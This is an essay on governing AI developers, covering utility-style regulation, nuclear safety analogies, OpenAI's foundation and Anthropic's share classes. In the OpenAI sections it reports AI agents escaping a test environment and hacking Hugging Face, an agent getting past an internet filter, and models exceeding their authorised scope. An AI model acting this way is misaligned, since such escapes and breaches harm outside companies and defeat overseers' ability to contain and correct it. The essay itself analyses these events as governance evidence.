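Few people who call AI a utility want all the terms of utility regulation to apply to it. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, made one of the most detailed cases for treating AI as a utility. They divide the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and find that a few companies dominate at several of these levels. They worry mainly that a company may use its power at one level to harm competitors at another. Amazon,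 for example, could favour its own AI products over those of its cloud customers.

Narechania and Sitaraman prefer to separate cloud companies from the businesses that depend on them. They compare this to the Hepburn Act of 1906, which stopped railways from carrying most goods in which they had a financial interest, to remove their incentive to favour their own goods over other people's. Where a company stays in both businesses, regulators could require it to treat its competitors as well as it treats itself, though this is harder to check. They also discuss publishing or setting prices, mainly as a way to stop companies from evading these duties by charging too much.

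*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concludes that the makers of the most advanced models may need to be regulated like public utilities. Training a leading model is very expensive, but each additional use costs little, so a developer with many customers can spread the training cost more thinly than a small one. *Treat AI Like a Public Utility* (2025), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, makes a similar proposal and also cites OpenAI's warning that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats.

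Much of the later work comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group that Sitaraman directs. Ramzanali and Rajan (2026), in *AI Neutrality*, propose a rule for companies that let other businesses build products on their models. The rule would bar these companies from discriminating unreasonably between similar customers in access, speed, cost or quality, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI*. The report's main example is Windsurf, a programming assistant that lost access to Anthropic's Claude after news that OpenAI might buy it. Ramzanali repeated the argument with Tom Wheeler in *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (2026).

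*The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) proposes similar duties only for companies that observable evidence shows to be gatekeepers. Others would start with the cloud. In *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025) note that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure.

In *After the AI Crash* (Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, 2026), Ramzanali also proposes separating AI development from data centres and chips. The Regulatory Review's *Preparing for the AI Bubble* compares the plan to the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking. The companies could still sign contracts with each other. But Amazon and Alphabet might have to sell their Anthropic shares, depending on how the law treated minority holdings, and AI developers would then lose two of their richest investors.

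None of these measures would do much to stop a dangerous system, and a carelessly written duty to serve could make matters worse. A developer may have good reason to limit a model that can find security flaws to customers it has vetted. A cloud company required to be neutral might have to rent computers to an unlicensed developer. Ramzanali and Rajan's wording leaves room for reasonable distinctions between customers, but a safety exception should be explicit, because a company that wanted to exclude a competitor could claim to be acting for safety.

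Representative Pramila Jayapal's bill of autumn 2026 deals more directly with dangerous systems. Every AI company would need a public charter to operate, which the government could revoke. According to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, officials would test models in government facilities, approve their release and control a switch to shut them down. Like utility regulation, the bill includes licensing and supervision, but it does not depend on an exclusive territory or a guaranteed return.

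Utility law regulates a company as a whole instead of one product at a time, and treating AI developers as utilities would do the same. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also recommends regulating large AI developers this way, although it does not call them utilities. *Are AI companies and digital platforms etc new utilities?* (Bryson, 2026) does call them utilities, and proposes that governments regulate them jointly through a treaty organisation that would secure each country a share of the proceeds. Countries without an AI company would also get a share, which American utility law cannot give them, but governments would first have to agree on the treaty.

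### Competitors and falling prices

Price regulation makes the most sense for a natural monopoly, a market that one company can supply more cheaply than two. Suppose training a leading model costs $10 billion a year. If customers spend $15 billion a year on AI, a second developer duplicates an expense equal to two-thirds of the market. If they spend $500 billion, the duplicated expense is only 2% of the market, a small amount to spend for competition. If training costs then rise to $200 billion, the share rises to 40%. Whether AI is a natural monopoly therefore depends on whether training costs or sales grow faster.

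McNish (2026), a law review article on natural monopoly, also considers how similar the products are and how long one company has led the market. AI developers have large economies of scale, but none has led the others for long. In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman himself describes how the small Chinese company DeepSeek matched or beat the American leaders with a fraction of their resources. In INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of later research with Vipra, Korinek describes fierce competition and asks whether a few companies will eventually dominate.

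AI prices also change much faster than a commission can set them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that the price of a given level of AI performance was falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If prices fall tenfold a year and a hearing takes ten months, a price that was right at the start is nearly seven times too high by the end.

Lantern would have a worse problem with its old computers. If a competitor with newer chips charged half as much, Lantern's customers would leave and it could not collect its $59 billion, whatever the commission allowed. An electricity company avoids this because its customers cannot switch to another supplier. So cost-based prices need something like the exclusive licence in OGI-1 and would not suit OGI-N.

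Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the technology changes quickly but the structure of the industry is fairly stable, so regulators need not wait. Their answer is more convincing for cloud computing, which three companies dominate, than for AI models. It is also a better argument for banning companies from favouring their own products than for fixing prices, because such a ban does not go out of date when a new model appears.

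### Regulators who serve the companies

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it should control. The electricity industry offers an early example of the risk. Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's electricity company, called for state regulation in 1898, partly because the exclusive territory that came with it would end competition and make borrowing cheaper. He and others then built giant holding companies. The biggest collapsed in the Depression, as Flood recounts, and Congress broke up the holding companies in 1935.

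AI companies ask for regulation too. Dario Amodei has called for binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) replies that the industry welcomes regulation only if it designs the rules itself. The clearest evidence of this is Anthropic's draft bill, which became public in October 2026. According to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and only federal judges in Washington could order the halt.

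Anthropic defended the bill as sensible policies it had promoted openly since June. The conditions would at least protect investors against arbitrary orders like the one that halted Fable 5. They would also give officials much less power than a nuclear regulator, which can close a plant without proof that an accident is imminent.

Truthout adds that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has already hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. Industry funding alone doesn't make a regulator weak. Nuclear operators pay most of their regulator's budget through compulsory fees, but they can't switch regulators if they dislike its findings, whereas a company that hires its own evaluator may be able to replace it.

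Critics on the right and left also fear that regulation would protect the leading companies from competition. The American Conservative argues that expensive rules would crush start-ups. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) opposes an antitrust exemption that would let AI companies coordinate a slowdown, and calls the request for one a ruse. A utility's exclusive territory would give the incumbent even more protection and leave the public dependent on a single regulator to control the company's prices and safety.

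### Profit and safety at nuclear plants

American nuclear power offers some evidence on how profit affects safety, because private companies have owned reactors both where regulators set electricity prices and where markets did. In both cases, they have needed a federal licence to build and operate reactors. The Atomic Energy Commission originally both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split those tasks between agencies in 1974, giving safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

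The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can close a reactor on its own authority. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The plant's owner was a price-regulated utility, and the dependable return this provided had not made its staff careful. Rothwell (1992) writes in *Can Nuclear Power Compete* that a rapidly changing industry and a series of accidents, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, overwhelmed the NRC's staff. AI changes much faster than nuclear power did, so its regulator could have the same problem.

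In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress also limited what reactor owners would owe after an accident. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the required cover at about $660 million. By 2024 it had risen to about $16 billion, most of it from other reactor owners, who must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor after an accident at any plant. Even this is far less than the total cost of the Fukushima disaster, which Japan's government estimated in 2016 at about $190 billion. Like shareholders' limited liability, this cap on liability makes licensing more important.

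However, the shared fund gives owners a reason to watch each other. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and rates them. Wolak and Taylor credit its monitoring and strong incentives as one reason the industry has managed risk relatively well. CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI* suggests that a self-regulatory model for AI might win political support where direct state regulation would fail. But AI developers would be revealing secrets to their closest rivals, whereas electricity companies with separate territories could share their mistakes without helping a competitor.

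Starting in the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to make money, while others expected better management. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold and those that were not. For example, if yearly incidents per reactor had fallen from 1.0 to 0.6 in the first group and from 1.0 to 0.8 in the second, this method would have attributed only the additional drop of 0.2 to the sales.

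Hausman used several measures of safety, including unplanned shutdowns, fires and workers' exposure to radiation. She found that safety improved after the sales, even though the reactors produced more electricity. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram had estimated in 2012 that the sales and the mergers that accompanied them raised operating performance by about 10%, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service.

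The likely explanation is that an idle reactor became much more expensive for its owner. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells power at $50 per megawatt-hour loses $1.2 million in revenue each day it is shut down. A price-regulated utility could often pass much of that loss to customers. Hausman's 2011 draft mentions the hope that corporations would work hard to avoid costly shutdowns. Good maintenance prevents both shutdowns and accidents.

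Private ownership may not be necessary for such gains. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) cites research on Indian states where unplanned outages at state-owned coal plants fell by 25% after the states gave plant managers more independence. The American buyers ran many reactors and could apply what they learned at one to the others, so their experience, as well as the profit motive, may have contributed to Hausman's result.

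The sales changed how the owners earned money but left the NRC's licences and inspections in place. They are therefore good evidence that profit and safety can coexist under a strong safety regulator, but they do not show that profit can replace one. In August 2026, American AI developers still submitted their models for government testing voluntarily, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*, although Senator Mark Warner had proposed making access compulsory.

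Hausman also measured fairly common events, such as fires and emergency shutdowns. Core meltdowns are so rare that a few years of records cannot show whether the sales made one more likely. Fewer fires and shutdowns are still reassuring, because small faults at a power plant often resemble the beginnings of large ones. Nobody knows whether small failures of an AI system predict a catastrophe as reliably. A system that hid its intentions might have an excellent record until it acted on them.

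Safety is also less closely tied to profit in AI than in nuclear power. A reactor in poor condition tends to shut down and lose money, but a dangerous model may run perfectly and sell well because customers want the same abilities that make it dangerous. The companies that bought American reactors were running existing machines, and no competitor was about to finish a more powerful one. An AI developer's riskiest decision may be whether to train its next model, and reactor owners faced no comparable decision.

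## OpenAI: a foundation, investors and state attorneys general

OpenAI faced that decision in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents broke into another company's computers. No American agency licenses the training of AI models, so OpenAI itself had to choose whether to stop or continue. A charity controls the company, investors own most of it, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise the charity.

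### A charity takes on investors

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, and by 2019 OpenAI's leaders wanted far more money for computers than donors would give. They created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and sold investors a limited claim on its profits. The subsidiary warned investors in its operating agreement that its duty to the mission took precedence over any obligation to make money.

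The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Suppose they invested $2 billion on these terms and nobody else had a claim on the profits. They would collect the first $200 billion the company paid out. The nonprofit would get $800 billion if total payouts reached $1 trillion, and nothing if they reached $150 billion.

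*The Economist* reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have left less for the public than the original cap suggested. After ten years, a cap of 100 times would have risen to about 619 times, and the investors in the example could have kept the whole $1 trillion.

### Five days in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nobody seriously disputed the board's right to dismiss him. Microsoft, by far the largest investor, had no seat on the board and no vote.

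More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Many of the employees stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. The fourth, Adam D'Angelo, is still a director.

The board had complete legal control but could not use it, because without its staff the company would have been worth very little to the mission or to anyone else. Any structure that relies on a charity or a founder's special shares to overrule the managers has the same problem, because researchers can still leave when a chief executive is voted out.

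### The conversion of 2025

OpenAI's next plan, proposed in December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's control. The company would have become an ordinary public benefit corporation, alongside a separate charity. According to Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the plan, the charity would have had no explicit connection to AI safety. Investors wanted a simpler corporate structure. SoftBank, which led a $40 billion funding round in 2025, could cut its investment by $10 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year.

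The two attorneys general objected, and OpenAI changed the plan. On 28 October 2025 the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. The restructuring removed the profit cap and gave all owners ordinary stock. The foundation started with 26% of the stock.

For the investors in the example, the exchange works out as follows.

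| Total paid out | Nonprofit's part under the original cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the stock |
|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $0 | $39 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| $1 trillion | $800 billion | $260 billion |

The foundation does better with stock if OpenAI is merely very successful, but much worse if OpenAI becomes as rich as its founders once thought possible, which is the outcome the cap was designed for. OpenAI partly made up for this loss with a warrant, a right to receive more shares later. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation will get "significant additional equity" if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The page does not give the number of shares, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the old windfall the warrant restores.

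### Owners without votes for the board

When the conversion closed, the foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's stake was worth about $130 billion, which implies a value of about $500 billion for the whole company. Bostrom hopes that charities with a mission to benefit humanity will own a significant part of AGI Corp, and the OpenAI foundation is the clearest example of a charity that acquired such a stake by being involved from the start.

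Only the foundation appoints the company's directors. It does so through a special class of stock, Class N, so this power does not depend on the size of its financial stake, which is probably shrinking. If the investors in the March 2026 round bought new shares, and the $852 billion valuation included their $122 billion, they received about 14% of the company. That would have reduced the foundation's 26% stake to about 22%.

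The foundation's board had eight members after the conversion, including Altman. Seven of them also sat on the company's board, the exception being Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. One of the seven was due to leave the company's board within a year. The foundation can dismiss the company's directors at any time, but most of those directors also sit on the foundation's board.

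OpenAI is also moving towards wider ownership. It filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, though *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that it had not set a date. In September Altman ruled out a listing that year. *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (NPR, 2026) quotes him calling it "ill-advised" because of worries about AI safety. *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang) reports that he also called even a 10% risk of human extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable.

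Safety may not have been the only reason to delay the listing, since investors were losing enthusiasm for AI shares that autumn. OpenAI instead raised money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. When Interfax-Ukraine published *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*, the round had reached $15 billion, half of what the company had hoped for. OpenAI's revenue rose to $10 billion in the third quarter, but its adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of stock for employees. At that rate, OpenAI will need investors again soon, and Interfax-Ukraine gives 2027 as the expected year of the listing. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI was already working with banks to raise money from wealthy individuals and ordinary savers.

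### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of Delaware and California could intervene because OpenAI began as a charity, not because they have any special authority over AI. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere. Both officials agreed not to oppose the conversion in return for a list of commitments.

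The most important commitment is that the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. If another three months of safety testing on a model would cost shareholders $20 billion, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore that loss, whereas the directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation would weigh it against the public purpose.

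This rule is stricter than the legal form requires, but it leaves the directors a lot of discretion. They decide in the first instance what counts as a safety question. They can also argue that the mission itself favours speed, because a delay might let a less careful competitor get ahead. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke in similar terms to reporters in August 2026, describing an "incredible feeling of urgency", partly to prepare for the same kind of development outside OpenAI.

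The Safety and Security Committee is the main check on the directors' judgment. Altman was one of the committee's four leaders when OpenAI (2024) announced it. He left that September, when it became independent under Kolter. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee inside the foundation and requires a contract that gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter may attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors. Fortune (2025) notes that the memorandum names only Kolter and the attorney general.

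The memorandum mentions halting a release but not a training run. The committee oversees development as well as deployment and can require "mitigation measures", so a lawyer could argue that it may stop training too. The memorandum could easily have made this power explicit. A power to halt releases would not have stopped the July 2026 attack, which began in a test.

California also requires senior managers to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and the company to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. The foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change of mission, a reduction in its Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the foundation's expense.

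An attorney general who disliked a proposal could use the 21 days' notice to negotiate or find grounds to go to court, but could not veto it. The memorandum specifies who may decide and for what reasons, and leaves the decision to them. It contains no test that a model must pass and no licence that the state could withdraw.

OpenAI's promise to stay in California is unrelated to safety and points to a conflict of interest, because a state that depends on a company's growth has a reason to treat it leniently. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus.

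This kind of supervision can't easily spread to the rest of the industry, because Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic have no charitable parent whose assets an attorney general must protect. If a competitor wanted to convert, sell or restructure itself, neither state could use charity law to demand a safety committee in return.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it improved its isolation and monitoring.

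OpenAI then found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. At that level, a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 7 August, the company said it would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards. It also held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks.

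Smaller training runs and most product work continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, rated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later with tighter limits on its hacking abilities. So the company delayed a valuable product at its own expense, but only for weeks, and it alone decided when the danger had become acceptable.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the new model was far more likely than the previous one to stay within its authorised scope. In one test, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to attack surrounding security systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But on 20 September, 23 days after the restart, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering its most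 capable models whenever they used tools.

OpenAI also disclosed that week that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. A few days later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

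### Who gave the orders

Management probably made these decisions. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI writes that "we paused" training, "held back" larger runs and "restarted" the biggest one, without naming a committee, a board or an official. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, so this procedure may have changed.

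The committee may still have influenced the pauses in private. It had the power to stop Astra's release, so it must have either approved it or chosen not to object. But *Path to Astra* does not mention the committee or the foundation, though it would have been a natural place to show the public that the charity's safeguards were working.

The federal government does not seem to have ordered the delay either. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The press accounts also attribute the September pause and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra to OpenAI, without saying who inside the company decided.

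The summer's events are therefore some evidence that a private developer will restrain itself, even during a race and while trying to raise money. The evidence is strongest for GPT-6.1 Astra, because shelving a finished product just before its launch gives competitors an opening. However, OpenAI acted after a public embarrassment, when investigators were already asking questions. These events do not show whether it would have stopped over a danger known only to its staff, or whether the committee or the foundation could make an unwilling management stop, which is the purpose of the structure.

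### The states go to court

California served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. Delaware followed with its own, a year after the state had approved the restructuring (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco.

Bonta called the July attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and said it was one of 80 known incidents. He also alleged that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both can be true, since a company can still mishandle a risk that is common in its industry.

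If Bonta is right about the culture, OpenAI may have broken its promise to keep money out of safety decisions. But the press reports claims of public nuisance and unfair business practices, which California could bring against a company that had never been a charity. A court can judge an escape and its consequences fairly easily. A promise about motives is difficult to enforce because it is much harder to prove that directors secretly thought about profit.

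The lawsuit suggests that California's financial interest in OpenAI has not made its attorney general timid. But he sued four months after the attack, and the quarterly meetings and safety committee already in place had not prevented the attack.

### How much control the foundation has

Critics of the conversion doubted from the start that the foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit company. The nonprofit's dismissal of Altman is a counterexample, but it does little to help OpenAI's case, since the attempt failed within a week and most of the directors behind it left the board.

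The conversion also limited the mission's absolute legal priority over profit to matters of safety and security. Under the 2019 agreement, the mission came first in everything the subsidiary did. Now, when the company decides what to charge, or which countries and customers to serve first, its directors may balance the mission against shareholders' returns. Those decisions largely determine whether AGI benefits all of humanity or mainly the people who can pay for it.

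OpenAI answers that the nonprofit is both in control and far richer. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the chair of the board argues that the foundation now has a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives, whereas under the old cap it would have received money only after enormous success. He is right about the money, as the table above shows. The foundation also kept much more power than it would have under the December 2024 plan.

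However, the foundation's stake also gives it a financial reason to avoid a safety halt. If it still owns about 22% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, its stake is worth roughly $275 billion, and a halt that cut the company's value by a tenth would cost it more than $27 billion. The warrant further increases what the foundation gains from growth. OpenAI presents this incentive as an advantage, but the foundation's job is to refuse dangerous growth, so it should not have too strong an interest in growth.

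The ban on considering money covers the company's directors and the safety committee. If they ignored a danger, the foundation's board would have to replace them, and that board has only a general duty to the mission. Its members could argue in good faith that another $27 billion for charity serves the mission too.

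## Anthropic: a stock market listing with five classes of shares

OpenAI's foundation both owns stock and chooses directors, but Anthropic divides those roles between two bodies. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, elects most of the directors. A separate fund is to hold the shares that Anthropic has pledged to the public benefit. The seven founders have a majority of the votes on nearly all other shareholder decisions.

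Anthropic described this arrangement in the prospectus it filed publicly with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026 and amended in November. The company said no other public company had a directly comparable structure, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. Anthropic also released its earlier confidential drafts. A lawyer who compared the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) found that the founders' majority was added late. In the first draft, the trust elected most of the board and the founders had no special share.

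### The sale

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and they began trading on the Nasdaq the next day. It had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, but raised the price and increased the number of shares to about 980 million, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About 956 million of these were new shares. Nearly all the rest came from the founders, who each sold 3,378,378 shares for about $280 million before fees.

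The shares first traded at $111.50. Within hours, investors who had bought at the offer price were about $28 billion richer on paper, while everyone else had to pay the market price. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that the banks managing the sale also had an option on another 147 million shares, which would raise the total to $93.5 billion.

The accompanying $26 billion private placement went to Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and the chip manufacturer TSMC. All six make chips or rent out computing power, so they have a commercial reason to want Anthropic to keep training larger models, whatever votes their shares carry.

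### Who holds which class

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, which Financial Express describes as follows.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | One per share |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Alphabet | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | No | 50.1% of the total on general matters |
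| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | No | Limited matters only |

Classes F and T consist of a single share each. The F share has no fixed number of votes, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. Its weight adjusts so that it always comes to 50.1%:

F votes = Class A votes × (0.501 ÷ 0.499)

There were about 7.4 billion Class A shares after the sale, so the F share had about 7.43 billion votes. If Anthropic issued another billion Class A shares, the F share would have about 8.43 billion. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when their owner sells them to an unrelated buyer, but the founders would keep their majority even if Amazon sold its whole stake to people who wanted to vote.

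Employees receive Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, according to thezvi.

### What the founders own and what they control

Suppose a pension fund proposes that Anthropic publish its yearly spending on safety. If every Class A shareholder votes in favour and Founder LLC votes against, the proposal fails by 49.9% to 50.1%.

The seven founders also own many Class A shares, which each can vote as they like. Financial Express lists their holdings after the sale, which total about 1.67 billion shares, worth $139 billion at the offer price. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at that price, excluding stock options and similar claims, so the founders owned roughly 13% of the company. Their own shares give them about 11% of the general votes, bringing their total to 61%.

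| Holders | Part of the company | Part of the general votes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven founders | about 13% | about 61% |
| Amazon and Alphabet | about 28% | None |
| Everyone else | about 59% | about 39% |

The figure for Amazon and Alphabet rests on Asianet Newsable's estimate from just before the final pricing.

If the founders gave away the 80% of their shares they have pledged to charity and remained members of Founder LLC, they would own about 2.5% of the company, but the F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes. A founder who sells too many shares loses membership, which somewhat limits this gap between ownership and voting power.

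Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct the F share alone. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that each of the seven founders has one vote inside Founder LLC, so directing the share takes four of them. Any four together own about 7% of the company. Some decisions need a larger majority. If one founder is absent and the others split three against three, the F share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders, provided there is a quorum. Public shareholders could then decide the result, but otherwise they need the support of at least some founders.

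### The trust's power over the board

The trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Holders of the F and A shares together elect the other three, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president and the chair of its board. Outside shareholders therefore cannot elect a director whom both the founders and the trust oppose.

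The trust does not run the company or set its strategy, and NDTV Profit notes that it has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive. But a board normally appoints the chief executive, so trustees who had lost confidence in Amodei could replace their four directors with people willing to dismiss him. Those directors could presumably also stop a training run or a release.

The trust might not be able to do this successfully. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, investors and customers asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, if the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it could not. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, she said she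 was still pleased to see companies thinking about the problem.

According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust if they act together. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described the planned employee shares as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did. The trust is therefore in a strong position if the founders and staff disagree about a danger, but in a weak one if they are united and wrong, which is when an outside check would be most valuable.

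Tying employees' votes to charitable pledges may help a little, since someone who has promised to give away most of her shares gains less personally from a higher price. But she may still want the price to rise so that the charities get more. Employees also own shares they have not pledged, and could sell up to a tenth of their holdings from the first day of trading.

The trustees' expertise is another weak point. The trustees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, a national security expert. Their chair, Buddy Shah, comes from global health. In thezvi's judgment, the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to KSL. Neither man made his career in AI. To challenge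 Anthropic's judgment of a model, the trustees would need technical advice that did not come from the company's managers.

Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and can skip some of the usual requirements. It uses one exemption, which allows directors who are not independent to serve on the nominating and corporate governance committee, so that Daniela Amodei, its president, can be a member. Such committees normally propose candidates for the board, so she may help select the people who supervise her and her brother. Anthropic says that most of its directors, and all members of its audit and pay committees, are independent.

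### When founders leave

A founder stops being a member of Founder LLC after leaving Anthropic, dying or selling too much stock, and the other members can remove a member for cause. The F share has no expiry date. It begins to lapse only when there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. Anthropic then waits another 450 days and takes the share back without paying for it, so the founders' majority could last almost 18 months after the number of eligible founders falls below three.

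Until that point, each remaining founder gains power as others leave. With three members left, two would make a majority, even though they might own less than 4% of the company. Neither the trust nor the public could choose their colleagues.

Once the F share is gone, the employees' special votes end too. Class A shareholders then decide general questions and elect three directors, and the trust still chooses the other four. The board is divided into three groups whose members serve three-year terms, so shareholders can replace only some of their directors in any one year. This hinders hostile takeovers but also makes the directors slower to respond to shareholders.

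Power would therefore pass mainly to the trust. Anthropic has planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to its mission acquires the T share. The directors would still have to follow the company's public-purpose provisions, but a hostile owner could choose directors who interpreted those provisions loosely.

### AGI Corp's shares in practice

Anthropic resembles Bostrom's AGI Corp in selling claims on profit to people everywhere while a small group keeps control. Bostrom left open how far votes and profits should separate, but his hypothetical Class C shares earned dividends, while Anthropic's F share earns nothing. New stock can never reduce the F share's voting weight. But Anthropic's founders have a large personal stake, so a collapse in the share price would hurt them far more than it would hurt someone who owned only Class C shares.

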